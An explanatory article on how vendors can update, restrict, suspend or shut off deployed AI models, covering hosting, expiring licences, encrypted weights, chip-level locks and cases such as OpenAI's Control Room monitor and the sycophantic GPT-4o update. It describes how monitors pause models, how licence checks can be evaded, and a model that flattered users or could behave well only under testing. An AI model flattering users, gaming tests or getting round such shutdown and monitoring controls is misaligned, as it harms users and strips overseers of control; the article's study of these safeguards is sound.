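# Vendor remote control over deployed AI models as a safety tool and a sovereignty risk

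## What a vendor can still control after an AI model is deployed

Vendor remote control over an AI model is the supplier's ability to update, restrict, suspend or shut off the model after customers have come to depend on it. A company that sells access to a large language model usually has this ability, because customers reach the model over a network and it runs on computers that the company or a cloud partner operates. The vendor can use this control to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but the vendor or a government with authority over it can also use it to cut off a hospital, an army or a country.

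Duke Health, a group of hospitals in North Carolina, depends on such a model. Its innovation institute built Scout, a tool that searches a patient's record and answers clinicians' questions about it with citations. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over eleven months. In an earlier randomised trial, Scout cut the time per task by 37.6%. The team estimated costs using Azure OpenAI prices, the rates for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, which suggests that the models run on Microsoft's machines rather than Duke's. If a new version of the model began to misreport drug doses, whoever controls the servers could withdraw it from every hospital at once, before most staff noticed the problem. But the same company could also suspend Duke's account by mistake during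 a night shift. Scout would then stop answering, and doctors would go back to reading charts by hand while patients waited.

A vendor's faulty remote update has already disrupted hospitals. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to millions of Windows computers, and the machines that installed it crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which data were available. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitoring and the portals through which staff view records. The repair could not be delivered over the internet, so technicians had to go to each computer in person. CrowdStrike's product was not an AI model, but the study shows how far one vendor's update can reach. The researchers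 measured outages by probing hospitals' internet addresses from outside, so their figures don't show how many patients were injured.

### Where the model runs

The vendor is the company that develops or supplies the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or offers it to its own users. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "provider" for roughly the same role as the vendor. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, one organisation can be both provider and deployer. Duke, for example, deploys OpenAI's models but also developed Scout. A European hospital that did the same would be the provider of its own tool.

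A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model to get outputs, which is called inference. When a clinician gives Scout a task, Duke's software sends text to the model and gets text back, but the weights stay on the vendor's servers. Duke's logs record about 90 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) exchanged this way. The vendor keeps control because each new request needs its servers, and the customer never has anything that would work without the vendor.

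A model that works like this is a hosted model. Some vendors instead install a proprietary model inside the deployer's own environment, which makes it a customer-hosted model. It may then have little or no connection to outside networks. Chavez's survey of what American providers sell to worried foreign governments, in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026), includes a Google cloud that a customer can run fully "air-gapped", with no link to other networks. A vendor cannot send a shutdown command to a machine it cannot reach, although it may still hold some power through the licence and future updates.

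Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a test of several open models on a task much like Scout's. The models ran locally, sent no patient data outside, and retrieved the relevant facts accurately in most cases, but they made some clinically significant errors. A foreign company could not switch off such a system in a Finnish ward, but neither it nor any other company could correct those errors remotely. The developer could publish a better version, but each hospital would have to decide to install it.

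*Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, advises developers to keep control of their models and to be careful with partners who have access to the weights, because its remedies work only while the developer has that control.

### Five acts

While a vendor has control, it can do at least five different things with it.

A vendor can update a model without interrupting the service. Google Cloud lets customers call its Gemini models through an alias, a name that always points to the latest stable version. When Google releases a new one, a deployer that uses the alias gets a different model without changing its own code. This is convenient, but a hospital that tested the old version knows less about the new one.

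A vendor can disable one function of a deployed model and leave the rest available. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stopped its chatbot Grok from making sexualised images of real people after an outcry over pictures of women and children, but people could still use Grok for other things. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block on editing such images covered every user of the social network X, including paying subscribers. Restrictions can also vary by jurisdiction. According to DW, xAI blocked the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear only where it is illegal.

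A vendor can shut out one customer by suspending its account, without changing the model. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, locked out Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm where about 60 employees used Claude. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, said on X that Anthropic had given no explanation, NDTV reported. Belo regained access after 15 hours, during which Claude kept working for other customers. The suspension was apparently a false positive.

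A vendor can shut a model down for all customers, regardless of what they have done. Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, disabling its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same day it received a US government order.

Retiring a model for commercial reasons has the same effect for the user, but the vendor normally gives warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and the company wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. It had tried to retire GPT-4o once before, but brought it back when some subscribers complained. Developers kept access through OpenAI's programming interface for the time being, so even a retirement may end one form of access and leave another in place.

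These acts overlap. A vendor can restrict a capability by filtering the model's output or by retraining the model to decline, and retraining is an update. *Deployment Corrections* also lists steps milder than suspension, including caps on how many prompts a user may send in a given time, shorter limits on how much text the model can take in at once, and bans on high-stakes uses. Its more severe steps include removing the model from the market and cutting the power. In one scenario, people misuse a model as an autonomous agent, and the developer responds by limiting prompts per hour for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. A hospital that had never heard of the list would be limited too, and the developer would then have to contact it about a fallback.

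### Recall and cut-off

Most of the dispute over remote control is about why a vendor acted, and a vendor can take the same act for different reasons. A recall withdraws or corrects a model because someone found a defect or danger after release, while a cut-off ends access for a particular customer, group or country, whatever the condition of the model.

The EU's AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. "Withdrawal" means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The definition of recall does not depend on motive, but under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu,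 this duty will take effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other.

In a cut-off, by contrast, the customer loses access to a product that works. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. Belo's suspension was also a cut-off, though on a much smaller scale and by the vendor's own decision. Anthropic's complaint was about the customer's conduct rather than a defect in Claude.

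A withdrawal of service can reasonably be called a recall if repairing the model would restore access, and a cut-off if the customer would have to change its behaviour, ownership or nationality. Some cases are harder to classify. The June 2026 order named foreign nationals, as a cut-off would, but it was prompted by concern about a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) refers to "recalling a commercial model". A government or vendor that wants to cut somebody off has an obvious reason to call it a recall, so the label alone is weak evidence.

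### Ability, authority and loss

These controls are usually called a "kill switch", which suggests a single mechanism operated by a single party. Broadly, the term covers any technical or legal means by which an outside party can stop a working system. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), that treating such a web of connected technologies as a single switch is "reductive". One problem is that the phrase conflates who is technically able to stop the model, who may lawfully order it stopped, and who bears the loss.

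The ability to stop a model is often the easy part. If a company controls the servers, stopping the model can be as simple as cutting their power or network connection. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall. But the company that controls the servers may not be the one that made the model. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given means of stopping a system, and they find such owners at every level from the chips to the network. An owner may be able to block a single internet address or disconnect a whole data centre, and the collateral damage would differ greatly.

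At Duke, Microsoft could presumably stop the servers. OpenAI might be able to act alone, depending on its terms with Microsoft. Duke itself can switch off Scout, and between May and July 2026 it phased out the option to search a patient's entire history, replacing it with a two-year window. Full-history searches cost a median of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window.

Authority to intervene comes from contracts and public law. A vendor's usage policy normally reserves the right to suspend customers who break it, and *Deployment Corrections* urges developers to write their emergency measures into contracts so that customers know what to expect. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* places these measures among the Commission's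 most extreme options. In the United States, the Commerce Department can act through export controls and the Treasury through sanctions, and some recent proposals would let officials directly order the use of a kill switch. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers who want such switches have left it unclear who would use them, what they would do and when using them would be justified.

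The authority to withdraw a model does not guarantee the ability to do so, or vice versa. The Commission could request the recall of an open-weight model, but the developer could not collect the copies. A cloud company could disconnect a paying hospital in seconds even if it had no right to.

The loss falls largely on people who took no part in the decision. About 60 employees at Belo could not do their normal work for 15 hours, and the only way to appeal was a Google Form, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). If Scout stopped working, some of the harm would fall on patients, who have no contract with Microsoft or OpenAI and may not know that a model was reading their records.

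Stopping a model can also hurt the vendor. *Deployment Corrections* lists reputational, financial and legal risks among the reasons a developer might hesitate, and Vermeer doubts that companies have the incentive to use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build. A vendor may leave a dangerous model running for too long if stopping it would mean losing its main product. It may also suspend a small customer too readily if little of that customer's loss falls on the vendor.

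### The kill switch and the long arm

Foreign governments also worry that the US government could access data held by American AI companies, and this often gets confused with the fear of a shutdown. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented a package of laws meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. At the same press conference she singled out the US CLOUD Act, which deals with access to data. Chavez, writing in *Lawfare* that July, argued that she had treated two separate powers of the US government as one.

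What he calls the "kill switch" disables or degrades a system by cutting off the access or updates it needs, through sanctions or export controls. The "long arm" obtains data. Under the CLOUD Act, the US government can compel an American provider to hand over data it holds abroad, and under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it can compel the provider to help secretly with surveillance of foreigners. If a hospital abroad used a tool like Scout, the US government could use the kill switch to stop the tool from working and the long arm to gain access to patients' records.

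Demands for data and shutdowns call for different defences. If the hospital alone holds the encryption keys, an order for its stored data yields scrambled files. But encryption doesn't keep a service running, so a country could spend heavily on privacy and remain just as vulnerable to a shutdown. A spare copy of the vendor's code in a neutral country, like the one Microsoft keeps in Switzerland for its European partners, might help after a shutdown but wouldn't protect against a demand for data.

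The discussion below covers only the kill switch, meaning the power to stop a service, whether the government or the vendor uses it. Chavez reserves the term for the government's power and treats the provider's own discretion as a separate risk. His example of that risk is SpaceX limiting Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service, which no US order required. For a deployer whose system has just stopped, the distinction mainly affects what to do next. A contract may give the deployer a claim against a vendor that acted alone, but a sanctions order overrides the contract.

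## How hosting, licences and open weights decide who can switch a model off

A model needs several things to keep running, and anyone who controls one of them can stop it. The way the vendor supplies the model determines how many of them the deployer controls.

### Following a request to a hosted model

Suppose a doctor at Duke asks Scout when a patient last took a blood thinner. Duke's software sends the question and parts of the patient's record to the model, along with a credential that identifies the account. The server checks the credential before the model reads anything. If the vendor has revoked the credential, as it might when suspending an account like Belo's, the request fails immediately.

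If the credential is valid, the server checks how much the customer has used the service recently. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, describes OpenAI's checks as a "decision waterfall". The system first compares the customer's recent use with its rate limit, the amount of use the vendor allows in a given period. A customer that exceeds the limit can continue without noticing any change if it has credits to pay for the excess. A vendor can also lower the limit to slow a customer down. If the vendor cut Duke's limit by 90%, Scout might work normally at three in the morning but fail for most doctors on their morning rounds.

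A safety classifier, usually a smaller model, may then check the request, the model's answer or both for particular kinds of dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon. When it finds some, the vendor's software can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model. The vendor can make the classifier stricter at any time and so withdraw one capability from everybody without retraining the main model. A fallback is harder for deployers to notice than a refusal, because an answer still comes back. If the classifier mistook a doctor's question about an opioid overdose for a dangerous one, the weaker model might overlook a drug in the patient's long record. Unless the vendor labelled the answer, the doctor would not know that a different model had written it.

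The request also names a model, by exact version or by alias. The vendor's software looks up the weights listed under that name, and the vendor can change the listing to substitute a newer version, go back to an older one or return an error. Requesting an exact version gives a deployer some protection against an unannounced update, but none against a withdrawal.

The request then reaches an inference engine, the program that holds the weights in the chips' memory and generates the answer. An engine stops if the vendor takes away its machines, which can happen by accident. OpenAI traced one disruption of about 30 minutes to the automated systems that allocate computing capacity among its models. A protective mechanism had paused some scheduling, but other systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once and took several inference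 engines out of service. Error rates rose for several models, including some in the GPT-5 series.

Switching off a model doesn't always stop what it has started. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an A-Team Insight article for the financial technology industry, points out that an agent may already have launched jobs, changed records or passed instructions to other services. To halt this activity, someone has to revoke the agent's credentials, block its access to tools or freeze its task queue. The deployer often controls these systems, so it may be able to contain an agent more completely than the vendor can. Duke, for instance, could presumably cut Scout off from patients' records whatever Microsoft or OpenAI did.

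### When a cloud company resells the model

A customer that buys a model through a cloud company usually has its account with that company, which issues the credential, sends the bill, sets the rate limits and runs the servers. If Duke buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft, as its cost estimates suggest, OpenAI may have no Duke account to suspend. OpenAI could ask Microsoft to suspend Duke, or try to withdraw the model from Microsoft, which would affect all of Microsoft's other customers for that model. Microsoft could suspend Duke without asking OpenAI.

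Resale therefore adds a company that can stop the service and leaves the developer with less precise controls. It can also slow a recall. The developer can quickly withdraw a defective version from its own service, but a reseller may keep its own list of versions and retirement dates, and its customers will go on using the defective version until the reseller acts. Their contract determines how much the developer can demand and how fast. A hospital that wants to avoid American control would also have to check who hosts the model, since a French model on an American company's cloud runs on that company's servers.

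Cloud companies often spread a service over several data centres so that it survives the loss of one. A-Team Insight notes that this also makes the service harder to stop. If an authority closed one data centre, traffic might move to another region and the application might only slow down, while unrelated customers in the closed building would lose their services. Disabling the model's endpoint, the address to which customers send their requests, causes less disruption to others, but the operator has to know everywhere the model is running.

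### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks the company's own model workloads across its research infrastructure, such as training runs, evaluations and data processing. The 35-second figure does not apply to Duke's requests, and the system cannot reach copies on a customer's machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, also treats containing models during research separately from protecting models that outside customers use.

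*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the halt works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alert or pause the job. To pause the job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests inference, the inference engine checks whether it still has permission and rejects the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the engine caches a recent permission for a short time instead of checking on every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay further. The company says its public services run on a more centralised system and already have their own means of taking down a deployment.

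If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines refuse every job it covers until it is working again. OpenAI chose this design, which engineers call "fail closed". A laboratory loses some research time this way. A hospital might prefer a tool that "fails open" and keeps answering when the control system is down, but then anyone who could break the control system could also escape it.

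### Copies on the customer's machines

A vendor loses most of these controls when the model runs inside the customer's own environment. The customer checks its own users' credentials and administers the machines and any safety classifier that came with the model. If the vendor delivers a static copy, which doesn't change after installation, a hospital can test it once and rely on the result for as long as it likes. But if the vendor later discovers a defect, it can warn the hospital but can't stop the copy, so the defect remains until the hospital acts.

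How much control updates give a vendor depends on who installs them. If the software installs updates automatically, the vendor can disable the model by sending a bad one, either on purpose or by mistake, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers. If the customer's staff test each update first, the vendor needs their cooperation. On an air-gapped network, somebody has to carry the update in, and the operator can keep running the old version for years. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came to include how much control the company kept over Claude on classified networks.

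### A licence that lasts 72 hours

A vendor can regain some control over a customer-hosted copy by making it depend on a licence that expires. The licence is a small file with an expiry time and the vendor's digital signature. The software checks both and stops answering when it has no valid licence. The software renews the licence through the vendor's server, and the vendor can revoke the licence by refusing the next renewal.

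Suppose a hospital's copy of a model renews its licence every hour, and each renewal is valid for 72 hours. At noon on Monday the vendor finds that the model misreports drug doses and revokes every licence. A connected copy will try to renew by one o'clock and be refused, and it will stop then if the vendor designed it to stop on a refusal. A disconnected copy won't receive the refusal, so if it last renewed just before noon on Monday, it can keep misreporting doses until just before noon on Thursday.

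Now suppose the model is fine, but a digger cuts the hospital's cable at noon on Monday. The last renewal was between eleven and noon, so the service stops between eleven and noon on Thursday, 71 to 72 hours after the cut.

The software cannot distinguish these two situations, because its renewal request goes unanswered in both. A customer could also disconnect the network cable on purpose to evade a recall. The validity period therefore sets both the longest delay in a recall and the longest network failure that the service can survive. The following example assumes hourly renewal.

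| Validity of each renewal | How long a disconnected copy can run after revocation | How long the service survives a network failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Up to 1 hour | Between a few moments and 1 hour |
| 72 hours | Up to 72 hours | 71 to 72 hours |
| 30 days | Up to 30 days | 30 days, less an hour at most |

If a licence is valid for one hour, the vendor can stop even a disconnected copy within an hour by refusing to renew it. But if the copy renews only when its licence expires, a brief fault at that moment also stops it. A fault in the licence server would be worse than a cut cable, because it would affect every customer. If it lasted 30 minutes, as OpenAI's capacity fault did, and renewal times were spread evenly across the hour, about half of all copies would stop. Renewing every five minutes would leave each copy with at least 55 minutes on its licence when a fault began, but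 that would not help a hospital that was offline for a day.

If each licence were valid for 30 days, a hospital could keep using its model through almost any network failure. But a copy that lost its connection just before a recall could give wrong doses for most of a month. If the vendor cut the hospital off, the hospital could use the remaining days to look for another supplier, but only if the software kept running until its licence expired, even after the vendor refused to renew it. A vendor that wanted fast recalls would not design the software that way.

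The expiry date matters most when the operator is out of reach or doesn't want to stop using the model. It matters less for a hospital that has only lost its internet connection, because staff can still hear about a recall by phone and switch the model off themselves. The date also works only if the machine's clock is right. On a disconnected machine, an administrator might set the clock back each evening so that the expiry date never arrives.

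### Encrypted weights and models on devices

An administrator who can read the weights can copy them into another program that has no licence check, without touching the clock. To prevent this, the vendor can deliver the weights encrypted and keep the key. When the customer starts the model, a process called attestation begins, in which the chip proves its identity with a secret that its manufacturer embedded in it and the machine proves that it is running the approved software. The vendor's server then releases the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even its administrators cannot read.

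The vendor can refuse to release the decryption key, but this takes effect only when the model restarts and needs the key again. To stop a running copy, the vendor also needs an expiring licence. The protection also has to cover all the hardware that handles the weights. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that Nvidia's H100 chip can encrypt the data that passes between a single chip and the rest of the computer. A model that runs on several chips would probably also need encryption on the links between them, which O'Gara and colleagues thought later chips might have. If anyone extracts the decrypted weights, the vendor can no longer stop that copy by withholding the key.

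Phones and laptops can also run small models without any connection. The company that controls the device's operating system or the app can replace or disable such a model through an update, so a developer that wants to withdraw the model may need that company's help. For example, a model that transcribes what an ambulance crew says into a tablet would keep working in a valley with no signal, even after a recall or a cut-off. The tablet would receive the update when it next connected, if its owner had left automatic updates on.

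### Why nobody can recall open weights

People can run an open-weight model with software from other groups, and that software doesn't have to contact the developer. Each download is a complete working copy, which its owner can copy again, retrain or rename. The developer could add a licence check to its own software, but users could switch to software without one. The developer may not know who has the weights.

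The developer of an open-weight model can stop distributing the weights, and the sites that host them can take them down. This makes the model harder for new users to find, but it doesn't affect those who already have a copy, and any of them can upload it elsewhere. The developer can also publish a warning and a corrected version but, unlike a car maker, has no list of owners to contact. The warning may not reach anyone who can act on it, since a clinic that bought its software from a local supplier may not know which model it uses.

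A cloud company that hosts an open model has more control, because it can withdraw the model from all its customers at once, as with any other model it hosts. So a hospital that rents an open model can still have it switched off by the cloud company, though not by the developer. Neither company could switch off the model for a hospital that runs it on its own computers, as in the Finnish test. If the cloud company withdrew the model, the hospital renting it could download the weights and run them elsewhere, provided it could find the machines. It couldn't do this with a proprietary model.

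### Locks on the chip

An outside party could still stop an open-weight model by stopping the chips that run it. Researchers have proposed AI chips that work only with a current licence, which would make stolen or smuggled chips less useful and let governments enforce rules on AI development. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence permits a certain amount of computation, a meter on the chip counts how much has been used, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The issuer signs each licence so that nobody can forge it, numbers it so that the operator can't use it twice, and ties it to one chip. Intel already does something similar for commercial reasons with its On Demand scheme, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip.

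*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an off-switch designed to be hard to tamper with. The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an essential function such as addition or data routing. A block that needs permission generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, who approves by returning a signed licence for that number. The block verifies the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working. Old licences can't be reused because the random number changes each time. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

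The chip stops unless it receives permission because, as Petrie points out, there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. This creates the same problem as the hospital's 72-hour licence. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection, and emergency channels such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. A second channel lets the authoriser issue shorter licences with less risk of locking out an honest operator. But in Petrie's main design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A hospital that lost its electricity and its network in the same storm would find its chips locked when the power came back, even if it had renewed its licences that morning.

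The authoriser's signing keys are another weak point. If every copy were destroyed in an attack, the chips would stop working permanently, and if the keys were stolen, the lock would no longer stop anybody. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys. He leaves open who those parties should be, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement.

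When a vendor revokes a model's licence, the hospital loses that model but can run another on the same machine. With a chip-level lock, an authoriser can refuse the chip's licence, and the hospital then loses everything that runs on the chip, including open-weight models and perhaps the software that reads its X-rays. The lock is a poor tool for recalling a defective model because it can't single that model out and has no effect on copies running on older chips without locks. It is better suited to limiting how much computation someone can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a regulator or treaty body give each chip a budget of operations, so that a very large training run would need fresh permission. The paper calls this a "pause button" for AI development. A hospital that uses a model only to answer questions about patients' records would need far less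 computation, but its chips would still need renewals once the budget ran out.

It is doubtful that anyone can build a lock that resists a determined government. Petrie's security blocks are a design for future chips. His earlier proposal, a firmware version, could arrive sooner because it uses security features that chips already have, but he concedes that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point might defeat it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that on-chip verification in general faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". If the security features turned out to be flawed, fixing them could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

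### Checking where a chip is

A location check is a more modest measure and closer to practical use. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent can't have come from more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the location further.

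A fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one, because a slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested line. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden country whenever the measurements don't rule that out. They also list false alarms, which could disrupt innocent users, as an open problem. Smugglers may try to speed up replies through private cables, which can mislead a server that expects ordinary internet delays. They may also try to copy a chip's secret key onto another chip in a permitted country. Chips in data centres with no outside connection can't answer a server on the internet.

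The method is cheap by industry standards. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The check works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would miss a chip that smugglers diverted on the way to its buyer.

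The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and by November Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text would let the Commerce Department choose among about four options, including location checks over the internet and periodic inspections. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite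 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He says they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

A location check shows where a chip is but does not switch it off. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, a draft of the bill avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches and prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process. A government that detected a smuggled chip would have to send inspectors, prosecute the seller or refuse further exports. Engineers could still combine a location check with a disabling feature. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that would restrict its own operation if it detected that it was in a country under export controls. A foreign buyer may struggle to verify that a chip with a location check has no such restriction, and suspicion of hidden controls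 was central to China's dispute with Nvidia.

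## The safety argument for being able to recall a model

Remote control costs customers some independence, so a vendor needs a good reason to keep it. The usual reason is that a vendor may discover after release that its model is dangerous, and will then need a way to withdraw it. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Some dangers appear only after a model's release.
2. Remote correction limits the harm faster than any alternative.
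3. The vendor is well placed to act.
4. The vendor will use the power when necessary and seldom otherwise.

The argument supports recalls but not cut-offs, so anyone who relies on it also has to show that vendors will mostly leave working models alone.

### Dangers that testing misses

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o, the default model at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users complained it endorsed delusions and destructive ideas.

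OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The company trains a model to give more of the answers that score well on several reward signals. The update added fresher data, changes to the model's memory, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. User ratings can favour answers that agree with the user.

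OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the other results were positive.

A critic could take this as evidence against the premise, since the testers noticed something before release and OpenAI only had to listen to them. A recall power might also make vendors less careful. *Deployment Corrections* concedes that competition may lead developers to play down risks before release and rely too heavily on fixing them afterwards.

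OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and now treats bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. This should make the same mistake less likely, but it won't catch a problem that nobody has thought to test for. *Deployment Corrections* gives several reasons to expect more such problems. A model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until its release. It might interact badly with other systems that the laboratory didn't have. Users might also connect it to new tools that make it far more capable than the version the developer tested, creating dangers that no earlier test could have found. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) therefore treats correction after release as one of several layers of defence, alongside testing.

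Tesla's Autopilot became dangerous partly because of how people used it. The system steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. According to its summary, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before the crash in 109 cases. In 59 of them, it was at least five seconds. Many drivers had stopped watching the road, and a short test with alert drivers might not have revealed that. Still, NHTSA found that Tesla was an outlier in pairing such a permissive system with such weak checks on the driver's attention, so other carmakers had apparently foreseen the problem.

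### How quickly a remote correction works

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Users did not have to do anything. If they had been running their own copies, each would have had to install the older version.

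Tesla also corrected its cars remotely. On 12 December 2023, after talks with NHTSA, it recalled about two million cars with Autopilot. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla told owners that the free software update would begin to reach some cars on or shortly after that day. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 cars (90%) by the end of the first quarter of 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025.

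The update enlarged the warnings on some models, checked the driver's attention more strictly in certain situations, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored the warnings. It also added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With that option on, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off the cruise control, and the car would slow down noticeably.

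Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) links at least 13 fatal crashes before the recall to foreseeable misuse by drivers, and counts 20 crashes of the same general types since. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), reports that agency testers covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could turn it on or off even while driving.

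The 20 crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because NHTSA did not yet know how many miles people had driven with the new software and had asked Tesla for the figures. But the test with the covered camera is worrying, because it suggests that at least one weakness remained after the update had reached most of the cars. A remote update can also be enough to deal with a risk. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of nearly 2.6 million Teslas with a feature for moving the car by remote control. *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* (Goytia, 2026) reports that the agency had linked the feature only to low-speed incidents and judged that Tesla's software changes had dealt with the risk.

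Remote delivery was fast in both main cases, but OpenAI had the advantage of being able to return to a version whose behaviour it already knew. Tesla had to write a new remedy and hope it changed how people drove. Tesla's recall also took much longer to decide on than to deliver. Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA had investigated for more than two years beforehand.

### When the update causes the damage

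A system that can send a correction to every customer within an hour can also spread a mistake that quickly. CrowdStrike released its faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported that in those 78 minutes the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's estimate, or less than 1% of all Windows machines.

The update included a file of new rules for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file contained bad data, but a bug in the program meant to check it let it through. When CrowdStrike's software loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected later, but it couldn't repair those that had already crashed. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the affected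 software was running again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but Tully and colleagues found 43 that were out for more than 48 hours.

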